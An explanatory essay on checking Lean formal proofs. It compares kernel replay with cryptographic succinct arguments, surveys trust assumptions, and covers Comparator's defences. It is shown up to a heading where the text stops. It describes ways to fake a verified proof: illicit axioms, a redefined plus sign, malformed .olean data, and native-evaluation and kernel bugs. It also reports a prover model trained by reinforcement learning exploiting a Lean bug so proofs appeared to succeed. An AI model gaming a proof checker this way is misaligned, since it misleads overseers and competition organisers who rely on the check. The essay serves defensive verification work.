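# What a Verifier Must Trust: Checking Proofs with a Kernel versus Accepting a Cryptographic Proof of the Check

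## Two ways to check a proof, and what it means to trust a check

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in which every step follows an explicit rule, so a computer can check it. Programs called proof assistants help people and AI systems write such proofs, and many of these programs leave the checking to a small inner program, the kernel. Someone who wants to be sure of a formal proof can run a kernel on it. Alternatively, somebody else can run the kernel and use cryptography to produce a succinct argument, a few kilobytes of data that serve as evidence that the kernel accepted the proof.

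Suppose a stranger claims to have proved a well-known conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. The stranger sends a mathematician the formal statement, along with either a proof file far too long for anyone to read or, keeping that file back, a few kilobytes of cryptographic data. The mathematician must decide whether to believe the conjecture while knowing nothing about the sender, who may have used an AI system or may be after a prize. The developers of Lean recommend their strictest checking procedure for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, well-paid proof competitions and unaligned AI. Sending a small cryptographic proof instead is still more an ambition than a routine. The developers of *Ix*, an early-stage platform for cryptographic proofs of this kind, aim for a certificate of about one kilobyte for the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library,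 which a computer could check in under 100 milliseconds.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, considered the long-file version, using Fermat's Last Theorem as the example. He separated the question of whether the file contains a derivation in the given formal system from the question of whether the derived formula means Fermat's Last Theorem. The first is formal, so a machine can answer it. The second is informal, and no machine can settle it because the formula must be compared with something that exists only in the reader's understanding. Kernels and succinct arguments are rival ways of answering the formal question.

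### Formal proofs, axioms and kernels

A formal system consists of a precise language, rules of inference, and axioms, which are statements a proof may use without proving them. In Lean, each statement is a "type", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof term for the statement that "p and q" implies "q and p" takes a proof of "p and q", splits it into its two halves, and pairs them in reverse order. The kernel works out the type of this term and compares it with the statement. A research-level proof has far more steps, but the kernel checks them the same way. According to *What is the kernel?*, a page in a guide for people writing their own Lean checkers, a kernel needs little more than a representation of expressions and declarations, operations for inferring and comparing types, and rules for introducing new kinds of objects.

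*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes for a cryptography course at MIT, describes the three axioms that most mathematics in Lean uses. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one object, as when they construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which supplies an element of any nonempty type. A Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. A careful recipient will check this list, because a sender could add the conjecture itself as an axiom, and the kernel would accept the resulting one-line proof as valid under its rules.

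Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. People and AI systems write scripts that call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble the term. The search may be wasteful or buggy, and its author may be dishonest, but none of this affects the kernel's check, which examines only the finished term. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named this property the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes their definition, under which a proof assistant satisfies the criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". Paulson points out that someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write that program and then needs to trust only the program and the logic.

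Much of the reason to trust a kernel is that it is small. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argued that a tool that verifies proofs must be simple, because otherwise it would need another tool to verify it, and so on without end. Pollack recalls J Moore remarking that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early theorem prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read the proofs, because the program's code was longer than all of them together.

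For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark in which AI models submit Lean proofs of conjectures. The evaluators trust the kernel, Comparator (a program that matches the submitted theorem against the intended one), and the sandbox around it, but nothing the model wrote.

The criterion requires somebody to store the complete proof. Stanford LCF, Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, ran out of memory for this reason. In its successor, Milner kept the theorems but discarded the proof steps, and used the programming language's type system to ensure that only the rules of inference could create a theorem. Isabelle, which Paulson helped to build, still follows this LCF architecture. Its kernel is also small, but Paulson concedes that it leaves no certificate a sceptic could check independently. Lean does keep proof terms. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users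 can export them and check them later, on another machine and with a different program, such as the checker nanoda. Below, "replay" means this kind of rechecking.

### Succinct arguments

In the cryptographic route, a prover makes a claim and a verifier decides whether to accept it. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) sets out the two basic requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a very small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

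Freivalds' algorithm, one of Thaler's opening examples, is a simple illustration of how a verifier can check a computation without repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C. Redoing the multiplication by the schoolbook method takes roughly n³ steps. The verifier can instead pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare C·r with A·(B·r), which takes roughly n² steps. The two results always agree if C is correct, and they differ with probability at least one half if C is wrong. A wrong matrix therefore passes k independent trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 40 trials.

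Such a bound on the cheater's chance of success is called the soundness error. Cryptographers often give it in bits, so 2⁻⁴⁰ corresponds to 40 bits. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, stresses that the error has an explicit bound and that repetition reduces it. Nobody can state a comparable figure for the chance that a kernel contains a bug. But the soundness error covers only the mathematics of the protocol, not programming mistakes in the verifier.

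In a proof system, in the cryptographers' strict sense, the soundness bound holds against every cheating prover, however powerful, while in an argument system it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument system, provided that finding one would take an enormous amount of computation, for example because the cheater would first have to break a cryptosystem. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, accepted this weaker guarantee in exchange for a short certificate for every computation, with a checking time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the original running time. The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on chance or on any limit to the sender's computing power.

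The stranger's few kilobytes must also be checkable without any interaction with the stranger. In an interactive protocol, the verifier poses random challenges, and soundness depends on the prover being unable to predict them. A transcript does not convince a third party, because the prover and verifier might have agreed on the challenges beforehand. Pollack raised the same difficulty in 1997 about written records of coin tosses. The standard remedy, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, computes each challenge from the prover's earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function, so the prover can send a single message that anyone can check. Many such arguments are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge".

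Many people call all of these "zero-knowledge proofs", which conflates two largely unrelated properties. An argument is succinct if it is short and quick to check, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim holds. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, note that practitioners use the label even for arguments that are merely succinct, and Thaler treats zero-knowledge as an add-on that designers can supply at the end. Amin, Burnham and colleagues (2023), in *Lurk*, list the two as separate wishes for formal mathematics: an artefact that is faster to verify than the original type-checking, and a way to demonstrate possession of a proof while withholding it. The maintainers of a library that publishes all its proofs may want only the speed, while someone who hopes to sell a proof may want only the secrecy and tolerate a slow check.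 Secrecy is mostly a disadvantage for the recipient, who has no proof file to replay if doubts arise later.

To make a computation provable in this way, engineers express it as a circuit, a system of equations that every valid run must satisfy. Writing a new circuit for each program is laborious and error-prone. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, avoids this by using a fixed circuit that describes a processor, so it can handle any program compiled for that processor. The guest is the program whose run the prover proves, and the verifying key is a short value that identifies the guest to the verifier. If the guest is a proof checker, the result is a wrapped kernel run, which is a succinct argument that the checker accepted a proof of a stated theorem.

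Pollack would probably not have been satisfied, because in the same 1997 paper he objected to Grundy's proposal to certify cryptographically that a tool had checked a theorem. He held that a proof checker may accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it. His objection seems right for a digital signature, which establishes only who vouches for the check. A succinct argument is harder to dismiss because it gives evidence that the check took place. But a recipient who accepts one still has not checked a derivation, and must rely on new assumptions.

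### The trusted computing base

A verifier's trusted computing base, a term from computer security, is everything whose failure could make the verifier accept a false statement. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the verifier depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

Estimates of this base's size in lines of code vary widely for Lean. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, while Freer and Subramanian put it at about 8,000. When Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users in *Trusted codebase size*, one guessed 20,000 and added that there is no sharp boundary between the kernel and the rest. The size is also unclear for Rocq, a related proof assistant formerly called Coq. In the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a user cites 18,000 lines, and a reply explains that recent changes have made it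 harder to tell what belongs to the base. HOL Light, which uses a simpler logic, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

Even an agreed count would be a poor measure because it leaves out so much. *Trust*, another page of the guide for authors of Lean checkers, lists what a user of an external checker still relies on: the logic, the checker's developers, the compiler for the language they used, probably a library for large numbers, and the operating system and hardware. In a discussion on the Isabelle mailing list with Makarius (2016) and others, Pollack spoke of "millions of lines of code" once one includes the compiler and the operating system.

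Those lines do not all matter equally. Pollack argued in 1997 that the checker deserves more scrutiny than the platform beneath it. Many people use compilers and processors every day for other purposes, and a recipient can repeat the check on different ones, whereas a bug in the checker is present on every machine that runs it. Some of the trusted base is not code. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues built a minimal checker for proofs that a program is safe to run, and they count the logic and the definition of "safe" as part of what the user must trust.

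Line counts are even more misleading for succinct arguments. The verifier may be a short program, but its result can't be trusted if the circuit, which isn't part of the verifier's code, lacks a necessary equation. Kolozyan and colleagues treat each stage of a zkVM as a separate trust assumption. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) points out that the compiler must also be trusted, because the argument is about the compiled guest, not the source code that people reviewed.

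A list of the components a check trusts is more informative than their total size. For the project in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, the list includes the Isabelle kernel, compilers, the parsers that read input files, the routines that print the verdict, and the human review of specifications. A printing routine might be only a few lines long, but a fault in it could make a rejection look like a success.

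### From an accepted check to a believed theorem

Up to six claims connect the word "accepted" on a screen to belief in the stranger's conjecture. Each depends on the one above it and on something else.

| Claim | What it further depends on | Full check | Succinct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepted the argument | The recipient's own computer | Not needed | Needed; the recipient sees it |
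| The guest binary accepted the input | The cryptography, the circuit and the verifier's code | Not needed | Needed |
| The checker accepted the proof | For a full check, the recipient's own computer; for an argument, a guest that really is the checker and an input that really concerns the theorem | Needed; the recipient sees it | Needed |
| The formal statement is derivable | A checker without a relevant bug | Needed | Needed |
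| The statement is true | Sound axioms and rules | Needed | Needed |
| The statement says what the reader thinks it says | The reader's grasp of the statement and its definitions | Needed | Needed |

A recipient who replays the proof sees the checker accept it and so starts at the third row of the chain, while a recipient of a succinct argument starts at the top and must infer that the checker accepted. Both then rely on the checker to get from acceptance to derivability, so a kernel bug threatens them equally. Even a successful replay establishes rather little by itself. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the small proof system Peano Lab, describes the system's "QED" as a deliberately narrow claim that a checker has validated one explicit certificate against one formula.

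The last two claims are common to both routes, and neither kind of check supports them. Pollack says that he is discussing derivability, not truth, and Micali uses "true" to mean derivable in a given theory. To get from derivability to truth, the reader needs some confidence in the axioms, and how much depends on the theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it is enough that the system is consistent. If the theorem were false, particular numbers would violate it, and the system could confirm this by plain arithmetic, contradicting the theorem it had derived. For other statements, consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can derive that a certain program eventually halts when it actually runs forever.

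An honest sender's most likely mistake is perhaps a formal statement that doesn't mean what the sender intended. The developers of OathTech's *lean-tcb*, an experimental tool that finds the definitions a human must review, give the example of a definition of "prime" that accidentally admits the number 1. Under that definition, a proof that 2 is prime would be valid but meaningless. Freer and Subramanian describe a subtler problem in Mathlib, which defines the derivative of a function as 0 wherever no derivative exists. A formula for derivatives can therefore omit conditions that a mathematician would expect and still be formally correct.

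The recipient can guard against this without reading the proof. According to Pollack, it is enough to read the formal statement, the outstanding assumptions, and the definitions on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly. With a full proof file, the checker can print these from the same data it has just checked. A few kilobytes of cryptographic data contain no definitions to print, so the stranger must send them separately, and the mathematician must make sure they are the ones the argument is about.

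## Checking a proof in full: the steps and what each one trusts

With the stranger's complete proof file, the mathematician can check the proof directly. How thorough the check must be depends on the sender, and each stronger check drops some assumption about them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which deliberately exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest colleague's file, it is enough to look for the two blue ticks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it.

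| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | Added axioms; unfinished proofs of earlier lemmas |
| `#print axioms`, the command that lists a theorem's axioms | Catches both of these | Theorems that a program inserted without sending them to the kernel |
| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches inserted theorems and faults in Lean's bookkeeping | A statement with an altered meaning; corrupt stored files; a compromised computer |
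| Comparator, which rechecks the proof outside the author's reach and compares it with a trusted statement | Guards against all three | A mistake in the trusted statement; a bug common to every kernel used; an escape from the sandbox |

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote Comparator to support AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. Volunteers had already built similar tools, including SafeVerify, which compares a submission with a reference file and replays its proofs through the kernel.

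### Why the author's own process is unsafe

The tactics in a proof file run as programs while Lean builds the file, with all the permissions of the user's account. A determined attacker could therefore take over the computer during the build, and no later check on that machine could be trusted. In *A better Lean checker*, a forum discussion opened by Rute (2025), another user pointed out that a file can even change the behaviour of `#print axioms`. If the verdict comes from the same process that loaded the submission, the submission's author may have faked it.

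The author need not intend any of this. Rute cites a bug exposed by a prover model from the AI company DeepSeek. Ordinary-looking tactics could make a proof appear to succeed although Lean had never recorded the theorem. lean4checker would not have caught this, because it doesn't check that the expected theorem is present. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes millions of attempts and repeats whatever earns a reward, so it can learn to exploit such a bug without anything like a plan to deceive.

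The .olean files that Lean saves after a build are another danger. They hold finished definitions and proofs in binary form, and a program that imports one maps it into memory and follows its pointers without validating them. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presented a short file that passed the kernel a malformed number, an object that Lean treated as a natural number although no legitimate operation could have built it. The kernel's built-in routines for comparing numbers returned contradictory results for this object. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the file could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom report listed only one standard axiom. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify passed the proof because they read .olean files, which preserve the malformed object exactly.

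Comparator rejected the submission. Before checking anything, Comparator has the submission written out as text, and in that text the object became 4294967296, an ordinary number. The contradictory comparisons disappeared, so the proof failed.

SafeVerify's developer published a repair within six hours. The tool was supposed to ban definitions marked "unsafe", one of which had produced the bad number. But it looked for them only after the replay, which skips such definitions. Hanson thought the trick could in principle have won bounties on Theorem Marketplace, a site that rewards Lean proofs. The site's operator replied that it ran on play money because of doubts about its robustness.

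Whether this was a kernel bug depends partly on what counts as one. SafeVerify's developer thought that a kernel with its own number routines should make them robust. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, called the number a red herring. He expected that an attacker could get the same effect from an .olean file whose pointers lead to the wrong places in memory, and no kernel can guard every pointer it follows. In everyday use, Lean's kernel gains speed by assuming that Lean's normal operations built all its input. Böving suspects that Rocq's kernel makes the same assumption and that similar tampering could fool it. He thinks the only consistent defence is to keep .olean files out of the checker, which seems right when the sender is hostile.

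### From a fixed statement to a verdict

The mathematician first writes the conjecture in a Lean file, called the challenge, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof belongs. A configuration file names the theorem and lists the axioms the proof may use. The stranger's file, the solution, must contain the same theorem with a real proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, a chapter on the build tool that now includes Comparator, the mathematician must trust the project's build configuration and everything the challenge imports, directly or indirectly. If the conjecture is stated with Mathlib, that includes Mathlib's definitions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, warns against compiling the solution before the check, because hostile code could rewrite the challenge to state a different theorem.

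Comparator then builds the solution, which means running the stranger's code. It does this in a sandbox, where the code can use the system's tools but can't read home directories. The code can write only to the project's build folder and has network access only while the build tool fetches dependencies. At this step, the recipient trusts the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox depends on Linux features, so the procedure is safe only on Linux. An earlier version of Comparator used a different sandbox with a known weakness, which users had to block with an extra command.

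A cautious recipient can instead build the solution on a separate virtual machine, or skip the build and accept proof data exported by a third party. The stranger can be that third party, because Comparator checks the exported data as they stand. The mathematician then never runs the stranger's programs, but the verdict applies only to the exported data, not to any source files the stranger may have published alongside them.

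The exporter is a separate program that turns an .olean file into text, with records for the names, expressions and declarations it contains. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the guide to writing checkers, does not count the exporter as trusted, because a checker examines its output. A garbled proof will normally fail the check. But Comparator also exports the challenge, so a fault that distorted both statements in the same way could in principle go unnoticed.

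The exporter also runs in its own process. Böving explained why when Rute asked about the design in *FRO's new verifier* (2025). A hostile .olean file might take over the program that reads it. If everything ran in one process, the attacker might then print "accepted". Because the exporter runs separately, the attacker can only send bad text to Comparator.

Comparator, which has never loaded the stranger's .olean file, parses the text and passes its contents to the kernel. For each declaration, the kernel checks that the name is new and that the claimed statement is a well-formed type with no stray variables. It then checks the proof term against the statement.

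The recipient trusts more software here than at any other step. An error in the parser could change what the kernel checks, and an error in the kernel could make it accept an invalid step. The kernel also relies on a library for large numbers, because counting up to a million by repeatedly adding one would be too slow. The recipient also trusts the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, the runtime (the support code that manages memory and files while a program runs), and the processor. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026) records a fix for one runtime fault, a memory overflow in the function that Lean programs use to read files.

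The option `--paranoid` requires five more checkers to accept the export. Some come from independent developers, some have machine-checked proofs of their own correctness, and some are written in Rust instead of Lean or C++. A bug in one checker, compiler or number library is therefore unlikely to get a false proof accepted on its own. The checkers all run on the same computer, but the recipient can move the exported text to another machine and repeat the check there.

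Comparator also compares the theorem in the solution with the theorem in the challenge, including every definition on which either depends. In October 2025, Böving conceded that a solution might tamper with one of Lean's basic definitions if the challenge did not use it. The tool now always compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially, which removes the most dangerous part of that risk. The comparison is syntactic, so the two statements must be the same expression, even if Lean can show that two different expressions are equal. This keeps the comparison code simple, but an honest solution may fail if its imports cause Lean to express the statement differently. Böving put the core of the tool, which checks the axioms, compares the statements and calls the kernel, at 176 lines.

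Comparator also rejects the solution if the proof uses any axiom that is not on the recipient's list. It reads the axioms from the exported data and doesn't rely on `#print axioms`, which Rute had described as user-interface code that could have its own bugs. Comparator compares statements and axioms before it runs the kernel, but the order doesn't affect the verdict because a solution must pass every test.

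In October 2025, the whole process took about 20 seconds on one core of a desktop processor for a recent proof of an Erdős problem, with Mathlib's compiled files already downloaded. Building and exporting took most of that time. This delay is a nuisance in AI training, where expensive processors sit idle while a checker runs, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe one important theorem. Comparator is now also used outside competitions. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a program for marking students' homework uses it to confirm grades instead of trusting the process that loaded the student's file.

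### A small theorem, and two ways to cheat

Suppose the challenge is the following file:

```lean
theorem one_add_zero : 1 + 0 = 1 := sorry
```

The configuration names the two files, the theorem and the permitted axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["one_add_zero"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
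}
```

An honest solution repeats the statement and replaces the placeholder with a proof:

```lean
theorem one_add_zero : 1 + 0 = 1 := by rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` claims that the two sides compute to the same value. After the build and the export, Comparator finds that both files use the same numbers, the same equality and the same addition. The kernel evaluates 1 + 0, obtains 1, and accepts. The proof needs no axioms, so `#print axioms` gives this report:

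```
'one_add_zero' does not depend on any axioms
```

Now suppose a dishonest stranger claims to have proved that 1 + 0 = 0, and the mathematician writes that statement into the challenge. The crudest trick is to declare the false statement as an axiom, here named `shortcut`, and cite it as the proof. The kernel accepts this, and the editor shows the blue ticks. But the report gives the trick away:

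```
'one_add_zero' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

Comparator rejects the solution because `shortcut` is not on the permitted list. If the stranger had left a gap in the proof instead, the report would contain `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean inserts wherever a proof uses `sorry` or is incomplete.

Rute gives an example of a subtler trick that doesn't show up in the axiom report. One extra line in the solution makes Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem then states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true and has a valid proof. The build succeeds, lean4checker finds nothing wrong, and Lean still prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Comparator rejects the solution because it compares what the notation refers to. The plus sign refers to Lean's ordinary addition in the challenge but to the new operation in the solution, so the two statements don't match. The same test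 catches a solution that keeps the name of a definition but changes its contents.

### When the formal statement is not what was meant

Comparator would have accepted the second trick if the altered plus sign had been in the challenge itself. A mathematician runs this risk by copying the challenge from the stranger's project, perhaps because the statement needs dozens of specialised definitions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes two ways to mislead a human reader without breaking any rule of the logic. A sender can alter a definition so deep in the chain of dependencies that no referee will look at it, or disguise a change with characters that look identical on screen. The guide relates both to what Freek Wiedijk called "Pollack consistency", which concerns whether users can be misled about what a system has proved. Some external checkers can print statements in a raw form that the source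 file's notation can't affect, which reveals a redefined plus sign if somebody reads the output.

The risk is greater when solvers must supply a definition as well as a proof. Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask solvers for a proposition called the answer and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer and prove the equivalence in one line. This solution passes every automatic check but doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Comparator's developers therefore insist that a further verifier, possibly human, examine every solution that includes such a definition.

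Rute expected a large share of challenges to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive without any challenge. He suggested that if the theorem is easy enough to state, the recipient can write the statement afresh, without looking at the stranger's version, and then use the stranger's theorem to prove it. If the two versions differ in a way that matters, this proof should fail or at least become suspiciously hard. Böving warned against letting software extract the challenge automatically from an untrusted solution, because the stranger could then influence the one file that the procedure takes on trust.

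### What the logic assumes

Even a faultless kernel shows only that a statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. The three axioms that a recipient normally permits have short formal statements:

```lean
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
```

Lean's axiom `propext` makes equivalent statements equal, `Classical.choice` supplies the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal in a quotient. There, `Quot.mk r a` is the object that `a` becomes when objects related by `r` are treated as equal.

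All three axioms appear in the reports of quite elementary theorems. Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, from the axiom of choice and the other two axioms, so any proof that uses this law to split into cases depends on all three. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of a function that returns the next odd number together with a proof that its result is correct. The proof splits into cases on whether the input is odd, so the report lists all three axioms.

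Set theory offers a measure of how much these rules and axioms assume. Most mathematicians use the ZFC axioms, which include the axiom of choice, as their standard. Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the added assumption that infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove that any exist. They correspond to Lean's universes, an endless hierarchy of types that contain other types.

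Since a consistent system can still prove false statements, *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a stronger result about Lean. Lean's logic proves exactly the sentences of second-order arithmetic that ZFC with the extra cardinals proves. Second-order arithmetic is a language in which one can speak of all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers.

One can carry a sentence proved in the set theory over to Lean by building a model of that set theory inside Lean and showing that the model's natural numbers match Lean's own. Bresolin and Mamino checked this direction in Lean. For the other direction, Carneiro had already interpreted Lean's types as sets, and under this interpretation a Lean proof shows that the sentence is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough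 to interpret it.

Their example is the twin prime conjecture. A mathematician who accepts ZFC and the extra cardinals and receives a valid Lean proof of the conjecture should also accept that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The result does not cover all of mathematics, because second-order arithmetic cannot quantify over all functions on the real numbers. It also concerns only the logic as defined on paper, so it does not protect against a kernel that implements that logic incorrectly.

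### Native evaluation

Some proofs depend on a long calculation, such as testing a property for every number up to a million. Lean's kernel can carry out such calculations, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating the result. The tactic `bv_decide`, which handles statements about fixed-length bit strings, uses the same mechanism. The kernel accepts the axiom without checking the calculation, so the recipient must also trust Lean's compiler and the C compiler that Lean uses.

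The recipient must also trust many manual substitutions. A Lean programmer can mark a function so that the compiler replaces it with a faster version, and nothing ensures that the faster version agrees with the definition the logic uses. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users of native evaluation are therefore trusting an unbounded set of extensions, not a fixed compiler. He thought the axiom report was useful only for confirming that a proof did not use native evaluation. The Lean Language Reference, however, describes tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy because the code they rely on, though larger than the kernel, is fixed and vetted. These positions are compatible, since an honest author will use the vetted substitutions but a hostile one can supply new ones.

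Until early 2026, every such proof cited the same general axioms. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change under which each calculation gets an axiom of its own, and gave this comparison for one theorem:

```
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
         Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
         bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
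```

The new form lets a reader find exactly where the calculation occurred, although it still doesn't list the substitutions that the compiled code used. An external checker has no access to Lean's compiler, so either way it can't confirm the result and can only accept or refuse the axiom.

A reader who looks only for unfinished proofs will miss what else the proofs trust. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) presents nine theorems about protecting cryptographic hardware and describes them all as "sorry-free". One calculation, about random numbers reduced modulo 3,329, uses `native_decide`, which the paper says adds the compiler to the trusted base. The paper also notes that the kernel could do the same calculation more slowly. Yet a table caption calls every theorem kernel-verified. The slip is harmless here, but an axiom report would have shown which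 theorems depend on the compiler without relying on the paper's wording.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code could be used to prove a contradiction. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug that the firm's researchers found, while using GPT-5.6 for code review, in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. When a program asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in the logic gave the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The researchers proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second by native evaluation. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction, the researchers derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean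 displayed the blue ticks.

Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later. The kernel had correctly checked a valid derivation from a false axiom. Users could see that axiom in the output of `#print axioms`, which listed it after the three standard ones under a name containing `native_decide`.

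If set to permit only the three standard axioms, Comparator would reject the file because of that extra entry. A recipient who had allowed native evaluation, perhaps for a long but legitimate calculation, would not have been warned.

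## How kernels have failed, and what a second checker catches

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published left an extra axiom that a careful reader could find, but a bug in the kernel itself may leave no trace. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept something that the logic forbids, and an attacker can usually turn it into a proof of False, from which any statement follows. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, posted to a security mailing list in August, Brossard (2026) described how to make Lean accept 0 = 1 with an empty axiom report. Replaying the stored proof didn't expose the error, because the second run used the same faulty kernel.

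According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean's designers had wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq, which Carneiro attributes to its kernel's many interacting features. Lean 4 replaced almost everything except the C++ kernel, which gained large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types, and a direct way to extract a field from a structure, all for speed. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. The redesign also made the old external checkers unusable, so users lost an independent check just as the kernel became more complicated.

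AI models now play a large part in exposing such bugs. Lean's developers fixed several in the official kernel between late July and late August 2026, and people had used AI models to find or exploit at least four of them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs, #14484, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It concerned free variables, placeholders that nothing in the surrounding expression defines. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained them but didn't apply the same test to "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean never unfolds. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only from inside the process that runs the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which runs the kernel on exported text in a separate process.

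The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and without gaps. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and later published a postmortem. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes it at length.

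The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this case by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of "list" just for trees, and checking the copy.

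The outer type may have a phantom parameter, which is one that none of its constructors' fields mention. The copy omitted this parameter, so the kernel never checked the type of the expression supplied for it. Someone who put a badly typed expression there could derive False. Lean's front end, which translates source code into kernel terms, checks this expression, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. But a proof file can contain a program that sends a declaration straight to the kernel.

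Comparator's precautions did not help here. They stop a submission from tampering with the checking process, changing the statement or adding axioms, but Kumar's file did not need to do any of these. The malformed declaration remained in the exported text, and the official kernel made the same mistake when checking it. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug even against someone using Comparator.

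The version of nanoda from a week earlier also wrongly accepted Kumar's proof, because of a different bug. Running nanoda as well as the official kernel did give a recipient more reason to feel safe, since Chris Bailey wrote it independently in Rust and it checked the phantom parameters. But an expression that extracts a field from a structure names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof had such an expression in exactly the place that the official kernel skipped.

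A week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug and a fix was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found around then because models had become strong enough to find them. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same bug.

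### What a second checker is worth against an attacker

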